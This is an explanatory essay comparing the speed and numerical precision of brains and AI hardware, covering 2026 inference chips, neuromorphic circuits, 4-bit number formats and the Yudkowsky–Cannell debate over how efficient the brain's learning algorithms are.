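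People do not seem to lack the neurons to handle several mental tasks at once. One realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies combined. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body, which can be in only one place and move in one direction at a time. They also suspect that much of the prefrontal cortex is used to switch between many small tasks, such as checking a mirror while driving. Neither idea has much direct evidence yet.

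Slow neurons make each decision take longer. In choice experiments, people process about 5 bits per second, so each extra bit adds around 200 milliseconds, or 20 steps of 10 milliseconds. If every neuron, synapse and axon worked 1,000 times faster and the brain kept its present organisation, all 20 steps together would take 0.2 milliseconds, and a person with a fast enough body could make such choices at about 5,000 bits per second. The senses would speed up by the same factor, so the ratio of sensory input to behaviour would not change.

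## Artificial neural networks on fast and low-precision chips

Artificial neural networks run on hardware without the limits of cells, so they show how much a network gains from greater speed and precision. On the fastest chips of 2026, a signal passes through one layer of a language model in about 2 to 11 microseconds, while a stage of neurons in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds. The chips are therefore roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times faster, far less than the million times or more that clock rates suggest. Engineers have chosen to give up most of the chips' advantage in precision, and now run many large networks with 4 bits per weight, about as many as a synapse has.

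### Two calculations of how fast machines could think

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a transistor, which can switch about a billion times per second, with a fast neuron, which they assume spikes 100 times per second. If the work of one spike took 1,000 switches in a row, a machine could do it a million times per second, 10,000 times as often as the neuron fires.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It explains that the 1,000 is the number of switches in a row, not the number of transistors. Hundreds of transistors might store the strength of a spike, and they could all switch at once, 1,000 times in a row. The calculation leaves out the steps that determine whether a neuron fires, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if those took well over 1,000 switches in a row. Their figure of 100 hertz is too low for fast neurons, some of which exceed 500 hertz, but it fits the roughly 10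 milliseconds a signal takes to get from one group of neurons to the next.

Ege Erdil (2024) bases the calculation in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* on a working GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes signals through its layers in order, and each layer multiplies the signals by large tables of weights (matrix multiplication).

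Erdil's example is NVIDIA's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second. Reading from its nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to keep most of the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these larger multiplications in a row, so each token takes at least about 20 milliseconds. Because the model must finish each token before starting the next, it can produce at most about 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

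The two calculations describe different machines. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a dedicated circuit for every connection, all working at once with their weights already in place. A GPU has far fewer circuits than the network has weights, so it has to fetch weights from memory and reuse the same circuits. A commenter on Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that NVIDIA's H100 can do about 560,000 16-bit multiplications at once. For a network with 175 billion weights, each multiplier has to handle about 310,000 weights in turn.

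The commenter argued that a machine with a multiplier for every weight could run a network one to two million times faster than the brain, but would need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil objected that 10^15 multipliers, about one for each synapse in a brain, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The commenter replied that the machine would consist of many chips with their own clocks. Neither showed that a million-fold gain is achievable, but even a 3-microsecond step would be about 3,000 times shorter than a step in the brain.

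Erdil also pointed out that computers' speed advantage over people varies enormously between tasks. At 50 tokens per second, a language model wrote perhaps 20 times as fast as a person types, while computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least 10 billion times as fast as people.

### What slows down a single stream of text

Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds depended partly on cost. Two hundred multiplications at the minimum of 4.5 microseconds each take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow 1,100 tokens per second, but most of the GPU's arithmetic circuits would then sit idle. Companies prefer to keep the circuits busy by serving many users together.

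Memory speed sets another limit. A model with 31 billion 8-bit weights takes up 31 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it for every token. A recent GPU reads about 8 terabytes per second from its separate memory packages, so one GPU needs 3.9 milliseconds per token and can write at most about 260 tokens per second for one user. Splitting the model between several GPUs raises the limit, as long as they can exchange results quickly.

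Reading a weight once and using it for many users also saves energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching a 4-bit weight from separate memory takes 20,000 femtojoules, about 280 times as much energy as one 4-bit operation in a 2026 data centre. If 280 users share each fetch, the fetching and the arithmetic take about the same energy. A GPU that serves one user at full speed uses most of its energy to move data.

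Prompts are much easier to process than answers, because all the tokens of a prompt are available from the start and the model can work on them at once. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which GPUs process the prompts and chips made by the company Cerebras generate the answers. The system produces five times as many tokens per unit of power as the Cerebras chips do alone, at the same speed for each user.

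Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to its arithmetic circuits and can read that memory 5,400 times as fast as a GPU reads its separate memory. NVIDIA gets a similar result with its Groq 3 LPX rack, which has 256 small chips, each with about half a gigabyte of built-in memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the rack reads 40,000 terabytes per second.

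At that rate, reading 31 gigabytes takes less than a microsecond. The rack takes 291 microseconds per token with a model of that size, so something other than reading must take up most of the time. NVIDIA explains that chips sharing a multiplication have to combine their results, and that every transfer between them has a fixed start-up delay while they choose a link, synchronise the two ends and settle conflicts with other transfers. NVIDIA's software avoids much of this delay by scheduling every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the program starts. A chip can also send its first 320 bytes of results while still calculating the rest.

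A message between two of these chips takes 350 nanoseconds, long enough for light in a fibre to travel 70 metres. The signal's travel time is therefore only a small part of the delay inside a rack.

Larger models need more chips and more transfers. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, shows how to spread Kimi K3, a model with about 3 trillion weights, over 59 wafers. The weights stay in place and only the signals move between wafers, taking about 2 microseconds per transfer. The 58 transfers take about 116 microseconds, which by itself would limit the model to about 8,600 tokens per second if each pass produced one token. To keep all the wafers busy, each works on a different user's request at any moment.

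Some methods produce several tokens per pass, which reduces the number of sequential steps without making each step faster. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Diffusion models refine a whole block of text over several passes. DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, generated at least 500 tokens per second on NVIDIA's cloud service in a test by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

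### The fastest language models of 2026

The fastest systems exceeded Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second within months. By August 2024, Cerebras was serving a model with 8 billion weights at 1,800 tokens per second and one with 70 billion at 450 (Willison 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). The table gives later speeds for a single user.

| Hardware | Model | Weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
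| Ordinary online service | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 35 |
| NVIDIA DGX B200, eight GPUs (2025) | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 900 |
| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | up to 750 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | largest models | over 10 trillion | over 1,000 |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | over 4,400 |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3,431 |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 17,000 |

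The first speed comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B*, and the GPU figure comes from TechIntelPro's *Cerebras and Core42 Launch OpenAI’s gpt-oss-120B at Record Speeds in 2025* (2025). StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* gives both speeds for that machine. GPT-OSS-120B is faster than its size suggests because it uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI services, also measured the LPX rack. The next-fastest public service for the same model reached 870 tokens per second, but Tom's Hardware points out that the rack handled one request at a time while the public services were shared. In NVIDIA's own demonstration, the rack reached 10,996 tokens per second.

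On these chips, leading models run slower than small ones but still far faster than models on ordinary services. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model runs 11 times as fast on Cerebras wafers as Anthropic's Fable 5 does on its ordinary service. According to NVIDIA, popular AI agents run at about 60 tokens per second. At that speed, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer take 83 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds on the LPX rack.

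The HC1, made by the Canadian start-up Taalas, comes closest to the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. Its weights are part of the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them. The model built into the HC1 reaches about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on Groq's, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a review by a contractor for Taalas. CNX Software (2026) reports that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of the Cerebras chip and costs a twentieth as much to build.

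Even the HC1 has too few transistors to give every connection its own conventional multiplier. Taalas lists 53 billion for the chip, or fewer than seven per weight, while the 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' estimate needs about 300.

Hard-wired chips also cannot learn, a drawback Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out in their imaginary device. The HC1 can run only the model built into it, though small sets of add-on weights can adjust that model's behaviour. The approach was still promising enough for AMD, one of NVIDIA's main rivals, to buy Taalas in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported.

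Dividing the time per token by the number of layers gives a fairer comparison with the brain than clock rates do.

| System | Time per token | Layers | Time per layer | Speed relative to a 10 ms brain stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's example of a GPU | 20 ms | 100 | 200 microseconds | 50 times |
| Kimi K3 on Cerebras at 1,000 tokens per second | 1 ms | 93 | 11 microseconds | 930 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4 | 0.23 ms | 36 | 6.3 microseconds | 1,600 times |
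| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | 0.059 ms | 32 | 1.8 microseconds | 5,400 times |

These ratios are rough. A layer does at least two matrix multiplications in a row, so it may do more work than a single stage of neurons. But if a system uses speculative decoding, its layers take longer than the table suggests. The networks are also much smaller than a brain, which has at least 12,000 times as many synapses as the HC1 has weights.

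Both sides of the dispute were partly right. The HC1 gets within a factor of two of the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares calculated, though with a small model. Erdil was right that clock rate is a poor guide to the speed of thought. If the HC1's clock ticked a billion times per second, each layer would take 1,800 ticks. But his figure of 50 tokens per second reflected how GPUs store and share weights, which later designs changed.

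English text has about three words for every four tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed writes about 560 words per second, 280 times as fast as a typist at 120 words per minute. But tokens per second do not measure thinking directly, and much of that lead disappears if the model needs to write a long chain of reasoning to answer a question that a person answers at a glance.

Higher speed also takes more power, as Cannell's argument about the brain would predict. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, report that the CS-4 uses the same basic wafer design as its predecessor and doubles the speed for each user by using more power and a higher clock rate. Chieng explains that a company can also make each request faster on the same hardware by handling requests in smaller groups, which lowers the total throughput.

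### Silicon neurons that run 1,000 times faster

Language models leave out most of what neurons do, such as spiking. BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, keeps the spikes and speeds them up. Each artificial neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage follows the same kind of equation as a living neuron's. The voltage changes as the circuit charges and discharges, so it doesn't have to be calculated step by step.

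The speed comes from the circuit's time constant, which is its capacitance multiplied by its resistance. A living neuron's time constant is typically 10 to 20 milliseconds. A 2-picofarad capacitor discharging through 5 million ohms has a time constant of 10 microseconds, so it reproduces the neuron's behaviour 1,000 times faster. The second generation of BrainScaleS runs at about this speed, which means it can reproduce a day of a network's activity in about 86 seconds. The first generation could run 10,000 times faster than biology or more.

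In 2019 Timo Wunderlich and colleagues trained a prototype chip with 32 neurons to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The chip strengthened synapses when a reward followed their spikes. It drew 57 milliwatts and ran at least ten times faster than a software simulation of the same network on an ordinary processor, while using a thousandth of the energy.

Analogue circuits are imprecise in two ways, and the experiment dealt with both. Manufacturing leaves permanent differences between any two circuits, which learning could compensate for by adjusting the weights. The circuits also varied randomly from one trial to the next. This noise made the network try different moves, which any system that learns from reward has to do somehow.

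In 2022, Benjamin Cramer, Sebastian Billaudelle and colleagues trained a full-sized chip to recognise handwritten digits. They ran the network on the chip, calculated the corrections to its weights on an ordinary computer, and repeated the cycle. The chip classified about 97 percent of the digits correctly, and its hidden neurons fired less than once per image on average. It handled up to 85,000 images per second, or one every 12 microseconds, on less than 200 milliwatts. The images were only 16 by 16 pixels, so this speed cannot fairly be compared with the 150 milliseconds people take to spot an animal in a photograph.

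The main limitation is network size. A second-generation chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, each with a 6-bit weight. A first-generation wafer had about 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses. The human brain has 100 trillion synapses by a low estimate, so matching it would take over 2 million of these wafers. Every synapse needs its own piece of silicon because the circuits can't be reused for different synapses, as a GPU's can.

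Faster neurons also need faster connections. If 86 billion neurons that each fire 0.7 times per second ran 1,000 times faster, they would produce 60 trillion spikes per second. Identifying the neuron that fired takes 37 bits, so the wiring would have to carry over 2 × 10^15 bits per second even if each spike went to only one place. Delay is less of a problem, because at this speed-up the 2 microseconds that a message takes between two Cerebras wafers would correspond to 2 milliseconds in the brain, well within the range of delays in real axons.

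The neuron-like circuits in BrainScaleS can learn and compute 1,000 times as fast as living ones, so spiking does not itself require slowness. No one has yet built a large enough network of these circuits to test whether it can match conventional AI.

### How number formats shrank to 4 bits

Until the mid-2010s, most artificial neural networks used 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less memory, so a chip can load them faster. Halving the bits per weight can double the speed of a model that is limited by how fast the chip loads weights from memory. Shorter numbers also need smaller circuits, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles.

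Chips store most of these numbers in floating-point form, with one bit for the sign, several for an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest for a fraction that gives the significant digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 65,504 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
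| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are far smaller than 0.5, so the format would round them to zero. Dividing the weights by a scaling factor first prevents this. For example, dividing 0.012, −0.0045, 0.0068 and 0.024 by 0.004 gives 3, −1.125, 1.7 and 6, which round to 3, −1, 1.5 and 6. The chip stores the rounded values with the factor, and multiplying them by it gives 0.012, −0.004, 0.006 and 0.024.

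If too many weights share a scaling factor, one unusually large weight forces all the small ones towards zero. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, every 16 values share an 8-bit factor, and one 32-bit factor covers the whole table. The format therefore takes about 4.5 bits per value, and a large weight can reduce the precision of only the 15 others in its group.

Chips also have to add up the products at higher precision than the weights. In the 8-bit format in the table, the next number above 256 is 288, so adding 1 to a running total of 256 leaves it at 256, even if this is repeated a thousand times. Chips therefore multiply short numbers but keep the total in a longer format, usually 32 bits.

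When a neural network adds up many products, their rounding errors partly cancel if they are independent. If the products mostly have the same sign, the relative error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, as it does when the brain averages over synapses. The relative error does not shrink when positive and negative products nearly cancel, which makes some parts of a network more sensitive to rounding.

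### Why training needs more precision than running

A network learns through many small changes to its weights, and low-precision numbers lose small changes to rounding. In BF16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. After 10,000 such additions, the weight is still 1 when it should be 2.

The usual remedy is to keep a second, more precise copy of every weight. In 2017 Paulius Micikevicius and colleagues at NVIDIA and Baidu trained networks with 16-bit arithmetic and stored a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Weight updates accumulate in the master copy, and the network calculates with a copy rounded to 16 bits.

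A chip can instead round randomly, so that 1.0001 becomes 1.0078 with a probability of 1.3 percent and 1 otherwise. Most additions of 0.0001 then have no effect, but the occasional larger steps make the total of 10,000 additions about right. Suyog Gupta and colleagues at IBM showed in 2015 that networks could learn this way with 16-bit numbers, while training failed with rounding to the nearest value.

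DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the training of DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion weights. In tests on smaller models, the loss, which is the error that training tries to minimise, stayed within 0.25 percent of its value with 16-bit training. The company found that its NVIDIA chips kept only about 14 bits when they added up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in sums of 4,096 terms. So it had the chips move their partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. It also kept the master copy of the weights at 32 bits and a few sensitive parts of the network at 16 bits or more.

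In 2025 NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in 8 bits. Its loss was less than 1 percent higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the training and about 1.5 percent higher at the end. To get these results, NVIDIA had to leave about 16 percent of the main layers in 16 bits, use random rounding for the corrections that drive learning, and mix values within groups to spread out unusually large ones. In December 2025 the company announced that it was training the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family in the same format.

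Microsoft's BitNet rounds each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which is nearly the coarsest rounding possible. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Multiplying a signal by such a weight means adding the signal, subtracting it or ignoring it. In 2024 Shuming Ma and colleagues reported that a BitNet with 3 billion weights predicted text as well as a 16-bit model of the same size and used less than a third of the memory. A 2025 BitNet was trained on 4 trillion tokens and has 2 billion weights, which fit in 0.4 gigabytes.

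BitNet also keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight during training. Suppose the copy starts at 0, each training step adds 0.00001 to it, and the three-valued weight changes from 0 to 1 when the copy passes 0.01. The weight then stays at 0 for 1,000 steps while the copy gradually increases, and changes to 1 on the next step.

A somewhat larger network with low-precision weights can match a smaller one with high-precision weights. In 2024 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained over 465 models at different precisions and fitted a formula for the number of full-precision weights that would do equally well. The formula is N·(1 − e^(−P/γ)), where N is the number of weights, P is the bits per weight and γ is a constant. If γ is 2.7, for example, a network with 8-bit weights does as well as one with 95 percent as many full-precision weights, while 4 bits give 77 percent and 2 bits give 52 percent.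 They estimated from these fits that training is most efficient at about 7 to 8 bits.

They also found that rounding a model's weights after training does more damage if the model was trained on more data. Taalas' HC1 chip, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, may be an example. The model was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, which is a lot for its size. The chip stores its weights with a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, according to Willison (2026) in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*. The Kaitchup reports that this clearly lowers the quality of the answers. Taalas plans to use 4 bits in its next generation of chips.

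Four bits per weight are enough for some of the best models of 2026. The published version of Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion 4-bit weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes. Chieng reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, compared with 88.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training Kimi K3 took far more memory than the finished model needs. According to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to the model, a single 16-bit copy of the weights takes 5.56 terabytes, and everything stored during training adds up to tens of terabytes. For each weight, a common recipe stores a 16-bit copy, a 16-bit correction, a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit running averages of past corrections. That is 128 bits per weight, 32 times as many as in the finished model.

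### What 4-bit networks suggest about synapses

Synapse strengths have an estimated precision of about 2 to 5 bits, which is similar to that of the weights in many artificial networks. NVIDIA's 4-bit format uses one bit for the sign, which a synapse does not need because an excitatory synapse stays excitatory. The other three bits give eight sizes, including zero. For synapses, Bartol and colleagues estimated 26 sizes, and Karbowski and Urban estimated 4 to 10. In both synapses and the NVIDIA format, larger values are further apart.

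In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, an engineer argued that 4-bit synapses might keep people from noticing differences smaller than 1 part in 16, which could explain why they ignore small risks. This explanation is unlikely, because artificial networks with coarse weights can still draw fine distinctions. The sum of 1,000 inputs with 16 levels each can take 15,001 different values, or almost 14 bits.

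The brain would also gain little from more precise synapses. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula with the same γ, going from 4 to 8 bits improves a network about as much as adding 23 percent more weights. If a neuron represents a synapse's strength by a current through ion channels, the 4 extra bits would require 256 times as many channels. Growing more synapses takes far fewer resources for the same improvement.

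Measurements of how much networks memorise support this, since they suggest that most of the bits in a high-precision weight hold nothing the network can use later. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even when the weights are rounded to 8 bits. John Morris and colleagues found in 2025 that models could memorise about 3.5 bits of random data per 16-bit weight, and only 3.8 bits per 32-bit weight.

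Learning is harder to explain if synapses have only 2 to 5 bits of precision. In the same discussion, Cannell argued that a weight's long-term store needs about 8 bits because it has to average many noisy signals, even if a network can run on 4 bits or fewer. If synapses learn in small steps as artificial networks do, they need either a more precise hidden record of their strength or some form of random rounding.

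Synapses could plausibly use either a precise master copy or random rounding. Enzymes such as CaMKII, which adds up a synapse's calcium signals, could hold the master copy, with the size of the spine as the rounded version. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi showed in 2016 that model synapses with several linked internal processes, some fast and some slow, can retain far more memories than simple synapses with the same number of visible levels. With random rounding, a synapse would stay the same after most signals to change and occasionally move a whole step. Measurements of spine size at a single moment cannot distinguish between the two methods, and they would not detect a master copy stored elsewhere in the synapse.

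We can learn much less from low-precision chips about unreliable transmission. A rounded weight has the same error every time, so training can compensate for it, as it did for the permanent flaws of the BrainScaleS circuits. But the response of a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 varies from spike to spike, with a standard deviation twice its average. Artificial networks can learn with this kind of noise, and engineers often switch off half of a network's units at random during training to make it more robust. The brain's synapses keep failing after learning, however, whereas engineers normally switch all the units back on after training.

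## Whether slow hardware tells us anything about the brain's algorithms

Neurons would probably be slow whether the brain's algorithms were good or bad, so their slowness is weak evidence about how well evolution designed those algorithms. But slow hardware limits which algorithms a brain can run. The brain may therefore learn about as well as any network of neurons could, but still far less efficiently than a well-programmed computer could.

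### Yudkowsky's inference from wasteful neurons

Yudkowsky's argument, which *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes at length, begins with ATP synthase, the protein that makes most of a cell's ATP. He writes that it may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and he estimates that their computation is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. General intelligence is younger still. The argument has four steps:

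1. Evolution brings a part close to the best possible only if the part is essential and very old.
2. Neurons are old, and they still waste almost all their energy.
3. The brain's algorithms for general intelligence are much more recent and more complicated than neurons.
4. Those algorithms are therefore probably far from the best possible.

Neurons' limitations can tell us about the brain's algorithms only if evolution could have made better neurons. If no cell could achieve an improvement, its absence isn't evidence about how well evolution searches. The figure of half a million, which Cannell disputes, measures how far neurons are from the physical limit. They seem much closer to the limit of what cells can do, in the cases researchers have measured. The thinnest axons are about as thin as the random opening of ion channels allows, and mammalian spikes let in only about 25 percent more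 sodium than they need.

A nerve in the giraffe's neck is better evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), a paper on how fast AI could improve by doing its own research, uses it as an example of how evolution can miss a good solution. The nerve runs from the brain down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up to the voice box, close to where it started. A direct route would need no new materials and save several metres of axon. Evolution has never produced one, because no small mutation moves the nerve to the other side of the artery. The brain's learning circuits may contain similar detours, but one example isn't enough to estimate how many.

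Cannell also disputes the claim that general intelligence is new. Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms and that humans have an early, crude version of something more general. Cannell thinks instead that the brain runs one general learning procedure and that a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Cannell estimates that the computation that goes into learning grew about tenfold in our ancestors, with a factor of three from a larger brain multiplied by another three from a longer childhood, and that this was enough to produce language. If so, the learning procedure is much older than humanity, and evolution has had plenty of time to refine it. The progress of language models partly supports Cannell's view, since a general learning procedure acquired many skills as companies trained it on more data with more computing power.

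Yudkowsky's conclusion also has a weak and a strong version. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he writes that it would be "genuinely bizarre" if the brain used computation as efficiently as any algorithm can. One can accept this modest claim without knowing anything about neurons. The much bolder version puts the brain's efficiency at less than 1 percent of the theoretical maximum, but his argument contains no calculation that leads to this figure.

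In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns against inferring one kind of efficiency from another. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He adds that they must use computation just as differently. By that reasoning, a ratio describing how neurons use energy is a poor guide to how well the brain uses its computation.

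### Cannell's inference from thrifty neurons

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, arguing that neurons are about as good as they can be on the brain's energy supply, and that the same process optimised the brain's wiring and learning rules over the same period. Cannell infers that the learning rules are probably good too, so programmers have less room to improve on them. Cannell offers this as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's case rather than as a proof, and accepts that it will not persuade someone already convinced that AI will improve explosively.

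Several measured features of neurons fit an energy or space budget, but two traits can evolve for the same length of time and only one end up well tuned. The number of sodium channels in an axon can change by a few percent at a time, and an animal with a slightly better number benefits at once. A learning rule also has settings that evolution could tune this way, such as how much a synapse strengthens after a spike.

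Replacing the learning rule with a different one may be much harder. Suppose a better rule needs four new mutations, each arising in one birth in a million and useless without the other three. All four would arise together in one birth in 10^24. The brain could therefore have nearly perfect settings for a mediocre rule. A better learning rule also helps an animal only through what the animal learns, which depends on luck far more than the speed of an axon does.

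Cannell has a further reason to think the brain's learning rules are good. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that intelligence is easy to find but takes a lot of computing power to train. It says that evolution found the basic method several times, and that AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s but lacked the computing power. If two very different searches arrive at similar methods, there is less reason to expect a far better one nearby.

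The two searches were not independent, however, because AI researchers borrowed ideas from the brain. They may also have arrived at the same method because it is the easiest to find rather than the best. A commenter on the prize announcement doubted that the two use the same method, and pointed to research suggesting that similar activity in brains and artificial networks is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

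Differences in ability between people pose a problem for Cannell's view. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* asked whether 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists would contribute more to science. Anyone who chooses the Einsteins accepts that one human brain can contribute more than ten times as much to science as another with about the same hardware.

Cannell's theory can accommodate this if harmful mutations keep appearing and hold most people below what the human design allows. The commenter suggested two other explanations. Helpful mutations may not have had time to spread, in which case evolution has not finished improving the brain. Or high intelligence may have disadvantages, so the average brain could be close to the best for survival but not for science. Scientific output exaggerates differences in efficiency, though, because whoever solves a problem a month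 before anyone else gets all the credit.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, AI could still surpass it by using more hardware. One commenter on the prize announcement noted that if an AI matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would cost less than the local minimum wage: 20 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is 2 dollars an hour. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for fewer than 250 million such machines.

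### Whether the two searches are related

Yudkowsky and Cannell both assume that how well evolution did with hardware predicts how well it did with algorithms. One could object that the obstacles were different. A cell would have needed entirely new materials to make a transistor, but it can alter a learning rule using proteins it already has. Evolution could therefore fail completely with fast hardware and succeed with learning rules, or the reverse, in which case neither result would be strong evidence about the other.

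A commenter on the prize announcement accepted four general claims by Cannell about the physical limits of computers, but called them "not-at-all sufficient" to support Cannell's view that AI will not improve explosively.

The speed of a computer's hardware doesn't reveal which algorithm it is running, and sorting is one of many examples. A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other. For 10 million items, this takes about 50 trillion comparisons, or 14 hours on a machine that makes a billion comparisons per second. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs only about 230 million comparisons, so a machine 1,000 times slower can finish in under four minutes.

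The quality of neurons is not completely independent of the quality of their learning rules, because the same mutations and natural selection shaped both. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, harmful mutations left axons only just good enough, and they could do the same to a learning rule. So how well evolution tuned the parts that cells can build is some evidence of how well it tuned the learning rules, but the lack of parts that cells could not build is hardly any evidence of this.

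### Algorithms that neurons cannot run

Slow hardware also limits which algorithms the brain can run. Bostrom argues that many useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. Forethought argues that the brain cannot run some efficient algorithms because neurons are slow, noisy and spread out, and each synapse can respond only to what happens near it. These algorithms need fast serial steps, exact copies of weights, or information from distant parts of the network. Even the best algorithm for neurons may therefore be much worse than the best algorithm for chips.

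The limit on serial steps is the easiest to see, though the brain can sometimes use more cells instead of more steps. Another limit concerns weight sharing, the use of the same weights in many places. An artificial network can look for an edge with nine weights, one for each point in a 3-by-3 patch, and apply them at all 50,176 positions of an image 224 points wide and high. An edge anywhere in the image then helps to train the same nine weights. If every position needed its own copy, as in the brain, the network would have about 450,000 weights to train, and what it learned in one corner would not help in another. Eye movements reduce this problem for animals by bringing the same object to different parts of the retina.

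The learning rule itself may matter most. Artificial networks usually learn through backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error at the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the correction to the weight from input j to hidden unit i is

Δw_ij = −η · x_j · f′_i · Σ_k e_k · v_ki

where η sets the size of the step, x_j is the input, f′_i is how strongly the hidden unit responds to a small change in its input, e_k is the error at output k, and v_ki is the weight from the hidden unit to that output. A synapse can detect x_j and the activity of its own neuron. It has no direct access to the errors at distant outputs or to the weights that lead there.

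A network could instead change one weight at a time and check whether the result improved. With a million weights, it would have to run a million times to learn what backpropagation finds with roughly the computation of three runs. The brain can also broadcast one signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a reward, to many synapses at once, but each synapse then needs many trials to separate its own effect from the effects of the others.

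Brains may be able to approximate backpropagation. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that artificial networks can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random weights, so no synapse needs access to the weights further along. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and related methods on harder image tasks and found that they did much worse than backpropagation. Better local rules may exist, so these experiments do not establish how much the brain loses if it cannot use backpropagation.

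Chips have limits too, such as the energy they need to fetch weights from memory. Forethought also notes that the brain's hardware and algorithms evolved together, while programmers who improve an AI's software have to work with existing chips. The brain's low precision seems to rule out few algorithms, since large artificial networks run well with 4 bits per weight.

### The best program for a given machine

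A definition from computer science helps to separate these claims. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected to the usual ideal of a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action with the best expected result. No real machine can do this in a complicated world, because calculating takes time. A chess program that works out every possible continuation will find the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

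They proposed to compare programs instead of individual actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average. In symbols,

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

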